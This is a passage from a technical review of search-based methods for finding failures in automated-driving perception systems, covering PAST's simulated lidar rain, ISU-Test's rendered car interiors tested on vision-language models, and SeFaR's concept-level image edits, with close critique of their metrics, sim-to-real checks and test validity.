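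Delecki and colleagues modified LISA to accept a random seed and return the log-likelihood of the disturbance it drew. To choose the seeds, they used the tree search from earlier aircraft studies, with at most 2,000 iterations per scene. LISA then alters the recorded sweeps, and the perception system updates its tracks and predictions. The search could choose rain rates of 20, 30 or 40 mm per hour in the heavy setting, and 5, 10 or 15 mm per hour in the milder one.

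The oracle's tracking thresholds stayed the same, but a prediction now counted as a failure only if all of CoverNet's five most probable paths ended more than 15 metres off. The oracle ignored any failure that also occurred for the same vehicle without rain. Without this rule, the search could have stopped at errors that the pipeline makes in clear weather.

### Failures in half the scenes

Random search used the same rain model and number of iterations but drew its disturbances at random. ISO removed points directly, without simulating rain.

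| Method | Rain | Failures counted | Scenes with a failure | Observations of the vehicle up to the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAST | Heavy | Tracking and prediction | 51.2% | 7.5 |
| Random search | Heavy | Tracking and prediction | 25.1% | 12.2 |
| PAST | Milder | Tracking and prediction | 31.7% | 8.6 |
| Random search | Milder | Tracking and prediction | 22.1% | 13.9 |
| ISO | None | Tracking and prediction | 69.1% | 5.8 |
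| PAST | Milder | Prediction only | 29.3% | 9.5 |
| Random search | Milder | Prediction only | 21.9% | 16.5 |

When the search counted both tracking and prediction failures, every failure it found was a tracking failure, because rain degraded the detections and the tracker failed before a wrong prediction could develop. Delecki and colleagues had to exclude tracking failures to find prediction failures. In one prediction failure, the test car was waiting at a traffic light while the car to its left accelerated straight ahead. With the rain that PAST had chosen, the pipeline predicted that this car would turn right and cut in front of the test car. Such a prediction could make an automated car brake hard for no reason.

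PAST took 90 minutes per scene on average, or nearly eight days for all 123 scenes on a desktop computer. Random search took 60 minutes per scene, so it could have made about 3,000 runs in the time PAST needed for 2,000. With equal computing time, the gap between their results would probably be somewhat smaller.

It isn't clear why the tree search found a first failure in so many more scenes. Delecki and colleagues attribute this to its learning which sequences of disturbances raise the reward. But their reward doesn't include a measure of how close a run came to failure, so until one run fails, the search has no way to distinguish near misses from harmless runs. The tracker's position error would be an obvious measure to add.

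The prediction failures PAST found were also more likely than those random search found. This may be partly because they came sooner, since a path's likelihood is a product with one factor for each sweep.

### Why the attack's higher figure is misleading

ISO found failures in more scenes than PAST, even though Delecki and colleagues limited ISO to 100 iterations per sweep and to points inside the true boxes of other vehicles. But ISO is a worse test of how the system handles rain, because it deletes the points the detector relies on, and rain does not select points this way. ISO's result shows that the detector depends heavily on a small number of points, which is useful to know when defending against an attacker.

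The sizes of the disturbances reflect this difference. In heavy rain, PAST moved or removed 4.1% of all points in the point cloud, while ISO changed only 0.11%. But ISO removed 8.1% of the points on the affected vehicle. PAST removed a smaller share of those points, although the exact ratio is unclear because the published figures seem to mix percentages with fractions. Against ISO, the paper's claim that PAST finds failures with smaller disturbances than the baselines is therefore true only for the affected vehicle. In the prediction-only test, PAST's disturbances were larger than random search's, both on the affected vehicle and across the whole point cloud.

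ISO also needs access to the detector's internal features, and it took 200 minutes per scene. It found no prediction failures, because a vehicle that the detector misses has no track from which to predict a path.

### What 51.2% measures

The 51.2% that Delecki and colleagues call a failure rate is the share of scenes in which the search found at least one failure. Each scene had up to 2,000 iterations and needed only one failure to count, so the figure does not measure how often individual iterations produced a failure.

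The same percentage of scenes with failures can correspond to very different failure rates for individual runs. Random search found failures in 25.1% of scenes. If all scenes were equally difficult and each iteration was one run, about one run in 6,900 would fail. If instead a quarter of the scenes failed in every run and the others never did, the search would find failures in about the same percentage of scenes, but one run in four would fail.

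The 51.2% is a lower limit on the share of these scenes in which the rain model can make the system fail. It isn't a failure probability, because it applies only to rain of at least 20 mm per hour, depends on how long the search ran, and excludes failures that also occur in clear weather.

### How likely is the rain?

PAST avoids unrealistic disturbances in two ways. It draws every disturbance at random from the rain model, so it cannot use a pattern that the model rules out. Among the failures it finds, it also favors those whose draws are more likely under the model. The attack on the taxiing aircraft lacked the first safeguard because it calculated the most harmful pattern of a given size.

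Both safeguards take the rain rate as given. For a run with a constant rain rate r, the full likelihood of the disturbances x would be

$$p(r)\prod_{t} p(x_t \mid r)$$

PAST leaves out the first factor, p(r), how often rain of rate r falls, so it can rank a failure in a rare cloudburst above a more likely failure in ordinary rain. Suppose rain of about 40 mm per hour falls during 0.01% of driving time and rain of about 10 mm per hour during 0.5%. A failure at 40 mm would then be as likely overall as one at 10 mm only if its pattern of drops were 50 times as likely, given its rain rate.

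PAST's rain rates are high. Two of the three rates in its milder setting exceed 7.6 mm per hour, the American Meteorological Society's threshold for heavy rain. Its heavy setting starts at 20 mm per hour, which is the top of the range in a year of natural rain data from Zhengzhou, China. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used more than 10,000 one-minute samples from that data.

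A tester could estimate p(r) from weather records. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, publishes worldwide maps of the rain rate that each location exceeds for 0.01% of an average year, or about 53 minutes (ITU, 2025). Kilic and colleagues drew rain rates from an exponential distribution, which makes heavier rain rarer, but its parameter of 0.05 implies a mean of 20 mm per hour, which is very heavy rain.

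### Checking the simulated rain

Simulated rain may also affect a detector differently from real rain at the same rate. Kilic and colleagues tested three detectors on clear, simulated and real rainy scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, and all three did worse in simulated rain than in real rain. PV-RCNN, for example, had a detection score of 63.9 out of 100 in clear weather, 42.2 in real rain and 35.4 in simulated rain. The real and simulated scenes had different traffic and unmatched rain rates, so these results don't show how much LISA exaggerates the effect of rain. They left a controlled check to future work.

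The choice of detector matters as well. On simulated rainy scenes of medium difficulty from another dataset, KITTI, PV-RCNN's score fell from 79.4 to 56.3, while the score of PointPillars, the detector in PAST, fell from 74.8 to 29.2. A pipeline with a different detector might well not fail in the rain that PAST found.

In *Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied LISA to nuScenes at five fixed rain levels. Four car trackers lost between 38% and 70% of their success score, which measures how well the tracked box overlaps the true one. The amount of rain made almost no difference. The best tracker scored 62.4 without rain and between 38.65 and 38.75 at all five rain levels.

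One of LISA's rules may explain this. For a surface with reflectivity ρ, LISA deletes the point if

$$\frac{\rho\, e^{-2\alpha R}}{R^2} < \frac{0.9}{R_{\max}^2}$$

where R_max is the lidar's maximum range, and no drop gives a detectable return in its place. With the 120-metre range that Kilic and colleagues used for KITTI, a dark surface with a reflectivity of 0.1 disappears beyond 35 metres at 40 mm of rain per hour, and beyond 39 metres at 5 mm. But it also disappears beyond 40 metres at a rain rate of zero, even if the real lidar had measured it there. For such surfaces, most of the loss would have nothing to do with rain.

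This could affect PAST's results. Its check for failures without rain used the original recordings, so if Delecki and colleagues kept this rule, the oracle may have counted failures caused by the range limit as rain failures. A control run with LISA's rain rate set to zero would separate the two causes. In PAST's random search, heavy rain raised the share of scenes with a failure by only three percentage points over milder rain, consistent with Zhao and colleagues' result.

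Tests with real water offer a more direct check. For *REHEARSE-3D*, Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues (2025) recorded lidar data under sprinklers at 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour and labelled the points that came from raindrops. They also used a different physical model to add simulated rain to the clear recordings, so that researchers can compare it with the sprinkler rain. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2026) describes recordings in artificial rain at 20 and 40 mm per hour, the two ends of PAST's heavy range.

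Even artificial rain needs checking against natural rain. Raisuddin and colleagues report average rain rates that match their sprinkler settings, but Xia and colleagues cite measurements from the same test site in which settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm. In their own facility, a single "drizzle" setting produced averages from 6.4 to 15.8 mm per hour along different paths in one lane. The artificial rain also had too many small, slow drops. Conditions for a lidar can therefore differ considerably at the same nominal rain rate.

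### From tracking errors to driving errors

PAST doesn't show whether a tracking failure would cause an accident. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests for unsafe driving. It uses a genetic search to inject camera and lidar faults, such as raindrops on a lens or a lidar knocked out of position, into the driving system Baidu Apollo. Like PAST, it compares runs with and without the disturbance, so it counts only failures caused by the fault. Tian, Ding and colleagues reproduced more than 60% of these failures on a real vehicle, while PAST's failures have not been checked on one.

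The consequences of an error also depend on the road. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, judge stop-sign detection by whether the car can still stop in time. At 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction time, they calculate a stopping distance of about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. PAST's thresholds of 2 and 15 metres don't account for this difference, and Delecki and colleagues say that manufacturers and policymakers should set the thresholds used in practice. Vassilev and colleagues tested cameras under a fixed list of conditions and found that fog and low sun reduced performance most. A search limited to rain could therefore miss the worst conditions for a camera-based system.

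PAST also returns only one failure path per scene. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) instead draws many failures from their probability distribution, as diffusion-based sampling did for the truck. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) estimates the failure probability itself.

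## Searching rendered car interiors for the errors of vision-language models

PAST added rain to recorded traffic, so it could only test situations that someone had already driven through. ISU-Test, which researchers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich published in July 2026, builds every scene from scratch. It tests camera systems that monitor the inside of a car, for instance to notice a distracted driver or a child on the front seat. Carmakers are increasingly trying out *vision-language models* for this job. These models take an image and a written question and answer in text. The rain study left open how systems compare under search and whether simulated failures also happen in reality. Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, address both questions by running the same search against five systems and rebuilding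 53 of the scenes in a real car.

### From a list of features to an image

ISU-Test describes each scene with 19 features, which cover the driver (gender, emotion, weight, height, T-shirt colour, seat belt and the position of a phone), a child seat, the light inside and outside the car, and loose objects such as a suitcase or a cola can. Most features have two to four possible values. The phone's position has eleven, and the suitcase can stand at any angle from 20 to 140 degrees. Even without the angle, the features allow about 3.4 million scenes, minus some in which objects would overlap. For most of the tested systems, one run covers 500 to 600 scenes.

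ISU-Test converts each value into a number from 0 to 1 so that a genetic algorithm can work on these features. Low, medium and high outside light become 0, 0.5 and 1, and a suitcase angle of 80 degrees becomes (80 − 20) / (140 − 20) = 0.5. Constraints then repair impossible combinations, such as a colour for a suitcase that isn't there, or a suitcase and a child in the same place.

The renderer needs manual setup once for each car model. Sorokin and Friedl used 3D models of the cabin and the objects, and took the driver's body from SMPL-X, a model of human body shapes learned from thousands of 3D scans. Adjustable points on the face make the driver look happy or serious, a surface-fitting tool wraps the seat belt around the body, and a panoramic photo provides the view through the windows. After this setup, the program can turn any list of features into an image without further manual work.

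The list also supplies the correct answers. In the question-answering test, the system under test answers questions about twelve of the features by choosing from fixed options, for instance whether the driver is happy or serious. The oracle compares the system's answers with the values given to the renderer.

This works only if the feature is visible to the camera. The front seats can hide much of a suitcase in the back, and a black belt is hard to make out on a black T-shirt. Such scenes may not be valid tests, like the scene with the pedestrian behind a wall. Sorokin and Friedl don't report testing how well people answer the same questions.

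### One scene through a generation

The score is the total weight of the correct answers:

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{12} w_i \, \mathbb{1}\{\text{answer } i \text{ is correct}\}$$

The weights come from discussions with BMW experts. Gender, emotion, the cola bottle and the cola can count 0.05 each. The other eight answers, which include the seat belt, the phones, the baby and the suitcase, count 0.10 each. A system that gets everything right scores 1. (The published formula also divides by the number of features, but then a perfect set of answers would score only 0.083 and every test would fail.)

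In this invented example, two scenes from the current population become parents. Tournament selection, the usual way to choose parents, draws a few scenes at random and picks the best. The two parents share all features not listed.

| | Parent A | Parent B | New scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Happy woman, belt on, black T-shirt | Serious man, belt off, white T-shirt | Same as A |
| Child seat | None | Facing backwards, with baby | Same as B |
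| Light | Medium outside, car lights on | Low outside, car lights off | Same as B |
| Suitcase | Yellow, back seat, 50° | None | Anthracite, back seat, 80° |
| Wrong answers | Belt | Direction of child seat | Belt, suitcase, suitcase location |
| Score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Crossover takes the driver and suitcase from A, and the child seat and light from B. Mutation then changes the suitcase's colour and turns the suitcase by 30 degrees. If mutation had moved the suitcase to the passenger seat, where the child seat already is, a constraint would have corrected this. If the new scene had exactly matched an earlier one, ISU-Test would have replaced it with a random scene.

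The program renders the new scene and gives the system the twelve questions. In the dim light, the system misses the dark suitcase and the black belt. Missing one object can count as two errors. The penalty for missing the suitcase is 0.20, because one question is whether there is a suitcase and another is where it is.

ISU-Test also rewards scenes that differ from earlier ones. The distance between two scenes is the number of discrete features in which they differ, plus the difference in each continuous feature divided by that feature's range. The new scene differs from parent A in the child seat, the baby, the seat's direction, both lights and the suitcase's colour. The suitcase's angle also differs by 30 degrees, out of a range of 120, so the distance is 6 + 30/120 = 6.25.

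The population would grow without limit if the program kept every scene. Sorokin and Friedl say only that the scores decide which scenes survive, but *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a closely related tool that tests text-based assistants. ISU-Test takes its encoding from that tool. A scene *dominates* another if it is better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest. The new scene, with a score of 0.70 and a distance of 6.25, dominates one with 0.70 and 2 because it is just as hard for the system and more unusual. It doesn't dominate a scene with 0.95 and 9, which is easier for the system but more unusual. STELLAR first keeps the scenes that no other scene dominates, then those dominated only by scenes already kept, and so on until the population is full. If the last group is too large to fit, it prefers scenes whose scores are far from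 those of the others.

The score does not measure near misses, so a system that barely recognises the belt gets the same credit as one that recognises it easily. This matters less than it did for PAST, because most of these systems make at least one error in 30% or more of random scenes. The search therefore finds errors from the start, and crossover can combine the difficulties of two scenes in one image.

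### Five systems at four thresholds

Sorokin and Friedl tested GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash, the small open model MoonDream2, and two BMW prototypes, ISU and the cheaper ISU-Flash. They compared ISU-Test with random search, which draws the same features at random and uses the same renderer. At a threshold of 1.0, a test counts as failed if the model gives one wrong answer. At lower thresholds, it counts as failed only if there are more errors or the errors carry more weight. The table gives the percentage of tests that failed, with ISU-Test first and random search second.

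| System | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2 / 71.7 | 46.5 / 18.7 | 10.5 / 1.8 | 3.8 / 0.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60.0 / 38.2 | 29.7 / 4.2 | 15.2 / 1.5 | 1.7 / 0.0 |
| ISU | 66.5 / 37.2 | 32.7 / 12.2 | 20.8 / 5.7 | 5.0 / 0.2 |
| ISU-Flash | 61.7 / 30.0 | 23.2 / 6.3 | 14.2 / 2.3 | 2.5 / 0.0 |
| MoonDream2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 98.0 / 95.5 |

The paper's headline result is a failure rate up to ten times as high as under random search. It comes from Gemini-2.5-Flash at a threshold of 0.8, where the rate is 15.2% against 1.5%, or about 86 failures per run instead of 8. At a threshold of 1.0, the same system's rate is only 1.6 times as high. The search helps most with scenes that cause several errors at once, which random search rarely finds. For MoonDream2 it adds almost nothing at these thresholds, since nearly any scene makes that model fail.

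The paper gives the rule for failure both as "at or below" the threshold and as "below" it, so it isn't entirely clear whether a score of exactly 0.9 fails at a threshold of 0.9. At a threshold of 1.0, the rule has to be "below", or every test would fail. The results suggest the same for 0.9. Gemini's most common error is the direction of the child seat, which lowers the score by exactly 0.10, yet its failure rate in random tests drops from 38.2% at a threshold of 1.0 to 4.2% at 0.9. If a score of 0.9 counted as a failure, the drop should be much smaller.

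GPT-5-Chat's results depend heavily on the weights. At a threshold of 1.0, it has the highest failure rate of any model except MoonDream2, but under search it has the lowest at a threshold of 0.8. Its most common error under search, 43% of the total, is to mistake a happy driver for a serious one, which lowers the score by only 0.05. If emotion had a higher weight, GPT-5-Chat would score considerably worse.

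In the captioning test, the system describes the scene freely, and four measures of text similarity compare its description with a reference caption, which is a template filled in with the scene's features. At a similarity threshold of 0.6, 19.3% of Gemini's captions failed under search, compared with 4.0% in random tests. For MoonDream2, search did no better than random testing, with failure rates of 53.7% and 54.5% respectively.

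These captioning failures are weaker evidence of errors, because a caption can differ from the template and still be correct. One caption that scored 0.56 describes the cabin in detail but doesn't give the driver's gender. Sorokin and Friedl also say it leaves out the seat belt, but it describes the driver as "buckled into the driver's seat".

### How varied the failures are

Several hundred failures are of little use to an engineer if they all show the same suitcase at slightly different angles. To measure variety, Sorokin and Friedl converted the failing scenes into vectors with CLIP, a model that gives similar images similar vectors, and sorted them into clusters. *Coverage* is the share of clusters that contain at least one failure found by a method. *Entropy* measures how evenly the failures are spread. If a share p_j of the failures falls into cluster j, and there are k clusters, it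 is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j$$

which is 0 if all failures are in one cluster and 1 (or 100%) if every cluster has equally many. Both measures come from *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023).

In question answering, coverage was nearly the same for both methods. It was 100% for the three public models, and the largest gap was for ISU-Flash, with 97.5% under search and 95.4% in random tests. In captioning, the search did much better:

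| System | Coverage, ISU-Test | Coverage, random search | Entropy, ISU-Test | Entropy, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 82.6% | 37.8% | 92.5% | 80.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.4% | 23.7% | 91.6% | 68.5% |
| MoonDream2 | 79.3% | 73.6% | 91.7% | 92.1% |

The clusters group images by appearance, so they are only a rough substitute for types of failure. A system that misreads the driver's emotion in every cluster could reach full coverage with a single kind of error.

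Coverage also depends on the number of failures found. If there were 20 equally common clusters, ten failures drawn at random would reach 40% of them on average, and forty would reach 87%, even though both samples come from the same clusters. The gap in coverage between the search and random tests is about this size for GPT-5-Chat. Since the search found far more captioning failures than random tests did for GPT-5-Chat and Gemini, much of its lead in coverage could come simply from having more failures.

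A later study from the same group removes this effect by drawing equally large samples of failures from each method. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, tested text-based systems, including assistants for navigation and car controls. Across all of them, search without a reward for variety covered 72% of the clusters, while random tests and the best search with such a reward each covered 78%. However, for a navigation assistant running on GPT-5, the reward reduced the number of failures the search found from 209 to 116, while random tests found 56.

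In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) give a theoretical reason to expect this kind of search to cover failures poorly. A search that keeps only undominated tests moves towards the edge of the failure region, where the scores are most extreme, and leaves the interior mostly unexplored. With two scores, the failure region is an area and its edge is only a line. They checked this on an automated parking system and a digit classifier. They tested a fine grid of inputs and measured how far each failing grid point was from the nearest failure the search had found. Rewarding variety and regularly replacing weak tests closed about half of the gap to random testing, but the search still did no better than random testing. An engineer who wants a broad picture of where a system fails should therefore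 run some random tests too.

### When search reverses the order of two systems

At a threshold of 0.9, random testing and search rank the two systems differently. Gemini-2.5-Flash fails less often than ISU-Flash in random tests (4.2% against 6.3%) but more often under search (29.7% against 23.2%). At a threshold of 1.0, Gemini fails more often in random tests (38.2% against 30.0%) and slightly less often under search (60.0% against 61.7%), though the gap under search is much smaller than the variation between runs.

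The reversal at 0.9 is probably real, but the evidence isn't overwhelming. The published standard deviations suggest that a single pair of runs would reverse either gap about one time in fifteen. Averages over several runs are more reliable, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

A search can find many failures in a system that rarely fails in random tests. Suppose system X fails whenever four yes/no features have one particular combination of values, and system Y fails on 8% of scenes with no pattern. In random tests, X fails 1/16 = 6.25% of the time and looks better than Y. The search then takes a failing scene for each system and flips each feature with a probability of 10%. For X, the altered scene keeps the critical combination with a probability of 0.9⁴ = 66%, so most new scenes fail too. For Y, an altered scene still fails only 8% of the time, because Y's failures don't depend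 on the features. Gemini's failures may be concentrated like X's, but Sorokin and Friedl did not test for this.

The ordering under search therefore depends on how common the failures are, how much they cluster and how well the score guides the search to them, as well as on the budget and the reward for variety. This ordering is useful for debugging, since clustered failures often have a common cause that engineers can fix, but it is a poor basis for choosing the system that will make fewer mistakes on the road.

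The random ordering comes closer to answering that question, but it doesn't compare failure probabilities either. If the random search gives both values of a yes/no feature the same chance, half of its drivers wear no seat belt and half of its cars have a child seat. Real drivers wear seat belts far more often, and most real trips have no child seat. A system that mostly gets child seats wrong would therefore look worse in these tests than in use. Importance weights can correct this for the random tests, but not for the genetic search.

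Such reversals also occur outside image tests. In the navigation tests by Sorokin and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had more failures than GPT-5 under random testing (71 against 56) and fewer under search (152 against 209). The counts come from two-hour runs, so the models' response times may also have affected them. Giving all systems the same adaptively chosen tests doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that the ranking of language models changed with the model used to select the hard questions.

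### Rebuilding 53 scenes in a real car

Sorokin and Friedl drew 53 scenes at random from the failing and passing tests of ISU-Flash and rebuilt them in a real vehicle. Two men and a woman played the drivers, and a doll played the baby. The work took up to six hours. Three people who had not worked on ISU-Test then compared each photograph with its rendered image and judged, by majority vote, that the two showed the same situation in all 53 cases.

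ISU-Flash answered the questions three times for each image, and the most frequent answer counted. The real and rendered versions agreed on a feature if the system was right in both or wrong in both, which happened for 89% of the features. They disagreed only 2% of the time on features such as emotion, gender and phones, but more often on suitcases in the back and belts on black shirts.

If all twelve answers counted in every scene, there were 53 × 12 = 636 comparisons and about 70 disagreements, or 1.3 per scene. That is a lot when one wrong answer is enough to fail a test. Some of the disagreements may be due to chance, because ISU-Flash's answers to the same image were more than 90% consistent but not always the same.

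The 89% measures agreement across all answers, right and wrong, so it is not the share of found failures that recur in reality. The sample included passing scenes, and even a failing scene usually has many more right answers than wrong ones. If 20 of the 53 rendered scenes had one wrong answer each and the system made no errors on the photographs, none of the failures would recur, but the agreement would still be 616 / 636 = 97%.

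The share that an engineer needs uses only the answers that were wrong in simulation:

$$\text{recurrence} = \frac{\text{wrong in both}}{\text{wrong in both} + \text{wrong only in simulation}}$$

Sorokin and Friedl sorted the answers into the categories this requires but did not report the result. Their conclusion that failures found in simulation largely transfer to the real world may be true, but the agreement rate doesn't show it.

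*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. A *false alarm* is a failure that occurs in simulation but not in reality, and it wastes engineers' time. *False confidence*, which is usually more dangerous, is when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality. A single rate of agreement between simulated and real results doesn't show which of the two errors occurred.

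An older driving study, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), reports them separately. It simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian hesitated on the road, then repeated selected cases on a test track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. Among the repeated cases, 62.5% of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. The first figure is based on only eight runs, five of which were unsafe on the track, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 91%. Even so, the two rates are more informative than one overall rate.

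A system can also give the same answer to a photograph and a rendering for different reasons. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compares which parts of an image a driving model relies on in real road images and in synthetic versions of the same scenes from ten image generators. The researchers identified these parts by looking for the smallest change to the image that would shift the model's output by a set amount. Agreement between the outputs was at best a weak guide to whether the model had used the same parts of the image. In a car interior, a system might recognise a seat belt in the photograph by its strap and in the rendering by an artefact at its edge. Both answers would be correct, but the simulated test would reveal little about how the system handles other real belts.

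### Attempts to make the images more realistic

Sorokin and Friedl tried to narrow the gap by processing the rendered images with *neural style transfer*, which gives an image the colours and texture of another while keeping its content. They adapted an existing network using 300 rendered images and one photographed scene, and chose the settings that looked best. Agreement with the real scenes rose by 2.6%. They suggest this may be because objects that are hard to see in the photographs also became hard to see in the processed images.

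The images still differed greatly from photographs. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower for more similar sets, improved only from 159.5 to 151.9.

In preliminary trials, Sorokin and Friedl considered generative editing with image models such as NanoBanana and GPT-Image-1, and with methods that guide a generator using the structure of the original image. The edited scenes looked more like photographs, but the edits sometimes moved the driver's arms or switched the camera from a front view to a side view. Narrower edits, such as a new shirt colour or a more realistic belt, also failed to preserve the scene.

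If an edit moves the driver's hand away from the phone, the feature list still describes the old position, so the test is no longer valid. Sorokin and Friedl therefore left these editors out of ISU-Test.

*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) puts a generative adversarial network inside the loop. This network, trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real, converts each simulator image before it reaches the system under test. The genetic search looks for simulator settings whose converted images cause errors. The correct answers still come from the simulator, so this method also depends on the conversion leaving the contents of the scene unchanged.

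## Editing images concept by concept: SeFaR

The BMW researchers left image editors out of their loop because an edit to the driver's shirt could also move the driver's arms. SeFaR, which researchers at the University of Virginia, Carnegie Mellon University and NASA Ames published in August 2026, uses such an editor. SeFaR changes one aspect of an image, such as the colour of the car ahead, and checks whether the system under test now makes a mistake. Unlike a genetic search, it uses text as feedback. A second model describes what changed in the failing images, and the most common descriptions determine the next edits.

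### Requirements as oracles

SeFaR (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses written requirements as its oracle because an image editor, unlike a renderer, can't supply the correct answers. Each requirement has a *precondition*, which describes the scene, and a *postcondition*, which restricts the system's output. In the main example, the car must not accelerate if a vehicle is in front of it, in the same lane and within 10 metres.

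In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) derived this requirement from Virginia's driving code. They deliberately made it weaker than the law, which requires a longer following distance. The requirement also forbids accelerating but does not require braking. Any violation is therefore illegal, but a system that satisfies the requirement may still break the law.

SeFaR starts with images that satisfy the precondition and on which the system behaves correctly. The editor then changes a concept that should be irrelevant to the requirement. If x′ is the edited image, N(x′) the system's output, φ_x the precondition and φ_y the postcondition, the system should still satisfy

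$$\phi_x(x') \Rightarrow \phi_y(N(x'))$$

A repainted car is still within 10 metres, so the system still must not accelerate. Experts have to decide which concepts are irrelevant to each rule. Under a rule about stopped school buses, for instance, replacing the bus with a sedan would remove the rule's precondition.

### From "vehicle in front" to teal

The experts arrange the concepts in trees, with general concepts at the root and specific ones at the leaves. In the driving example, "vehicle in front" branches into type and colour. Type branches into truck, bus and sedan, and colour into black, green and blue. Each of these lists also has a placeholder for concepts the experts didn't think of.

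A round of testing has five steps:

1. The image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, receives an image, an instruction to change one concept, and a list of changes to avoid. ChatGPT writes the instruction and the list from a template.
2. The system under test runs on the edited image. If its output violates the postcondition, SeFaR keeps the original and the edited image as a pair.
3. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compares the two images in each failing pair. It looks for changes in the concepts one level down the tree and, if there is a placeholder, for any other changes.
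4. A language model turns each description into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. A clustering algorithm then groups descriptions such as "blue" and "Dark Blue".
5. The clusters that cover the most failing pairs supply the concepts for the next round. SeFaR can drop concepts that caused no failures and postpone those that caused few.

In the driving example, the first round replaced the whole vehicle in front. Colour and type had changed in the failing images, so the next round edited each separately. The failing colour edits produced clusters for blue, green and teal. Teal was not in the experts' tree, so SeFaR added it.

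A search over a fixed list of features, like the one for car interiors, couldn't have made these additions. Teal is a minor one, since it lies between two colours already on the list, but the describing model also added lighting, tree density and traffic light poles to the background tree.

### Tests on simulated roads, a campus and Mars

Mozumder and colleagues used three datasets:

| Dataset | Images | System under test | Requirements |
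|---|---|---|---|
| SGSM | Simulated driving in CARLA | Network that outputs steering and acceleration | Rules from Virginia's driving code |
| RRAV | Camera of an experimental NASA rover on a campus | YOLOv8 object detector | Detect traffic cones and pedestrians in the rover's path |
| AI4Mars | Greyscale photographs from NASA's Mars rovers | DeepLabV3, which assigns a terrain type to each pixel | Detect big rocks |

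For each requirement, SeFaR edited each of 100 starting images ten times per concept, which gave 1,000 tests per concept. The Mars images were photographs. For the other two datasets, image generators trained on the recordings produced the starting images, so the editor was often altering an already synthetic image.

According to automatic checks, 93.4% of the edited images still satisfied the precondition. The average was 91.3% for simulated driving, 95.5% for the campus rover and 99.7% for Mars. On average, 16.3% of the tests failed. This rate depends on which concepts the experts chose, and it excludes images on which the system failed before any editing.

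Some of the individual results were:

| Requirement | Edited concept | Tests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Green vehicle | 39.7% |
| | Blue vehicle | 11.3% |
| | Truck | 10.5% |
| | Green truck | 25.5% |
| Accelerate at a green light if the road is clear | Whole background | 63.7% |
| | Lighting | 19.2% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Whole background | 90.3% |
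| | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic light pole | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and traffic light pole | 51.3% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |
| | Strong winds or sun glare | 0% |

Failure rates rose with depth in the vehicle tree but fell in the background tree. Moving down a tree raises the failure rate by concentrating the tests on a harmful value, such as green, but lowers it by making each edit smaller. An edit to the whole background can change the trees, buildings and light at once, and none of the narrower background edits in the table causes nearly as many failures. The concepts at the bottom of the background tree therefore explain only part of the failures caused by editing the whole background.

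Mozumder and colleagues say that combined changes amplify the system's weaknesses. For lighting and traffic light poles, the evidence for this is thin. If the two edits caused failures independently, together they would cause

$$1 - (1 - 0.291)(1 - 0.267) = 48.0\%$$

which is close to the observed 51.3%. For green trucks, the same calculation gives 46.0%, far more than the observed 25.5%. Making the green vehicle a truck seems to have helped the system.

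The 90.3% may also include many trivial errors. *RBT4DNN* counted any steering value on the wrong side of zero as a violation. If SeFaR kept this rule, an edit that moved the steering from very slightly right to very slightly left would count as a failure. The pass rates don't show how far the car would have turned.

### Invalid tests among the failures

The 93.4% covers both passing and failing tests, but invalid tests are more likely to fail. An edit that moves the vehicle ahead from 9 metres away to 15, for example, produces an invalid test. *RBT4DNN* reports a manual check of 30 failing tests for the green-light requirement, and none satisfied the precondition. Every image had a vehicle within 10 metres, so the system was right not to accelerate.

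The automatic check rejected 15.7% of the images from SeFaR's whole-background edits under the same requirement. Even if all the rejected images failed, 48% of the tests would still be valid failures. Invalid images could explain a larger share of the failures from narrower edits. If 8.7% of the blue-vehicle images were invalid, the average rate for simulated driving, they could account for more than three quarters of the 11.3% that failed.

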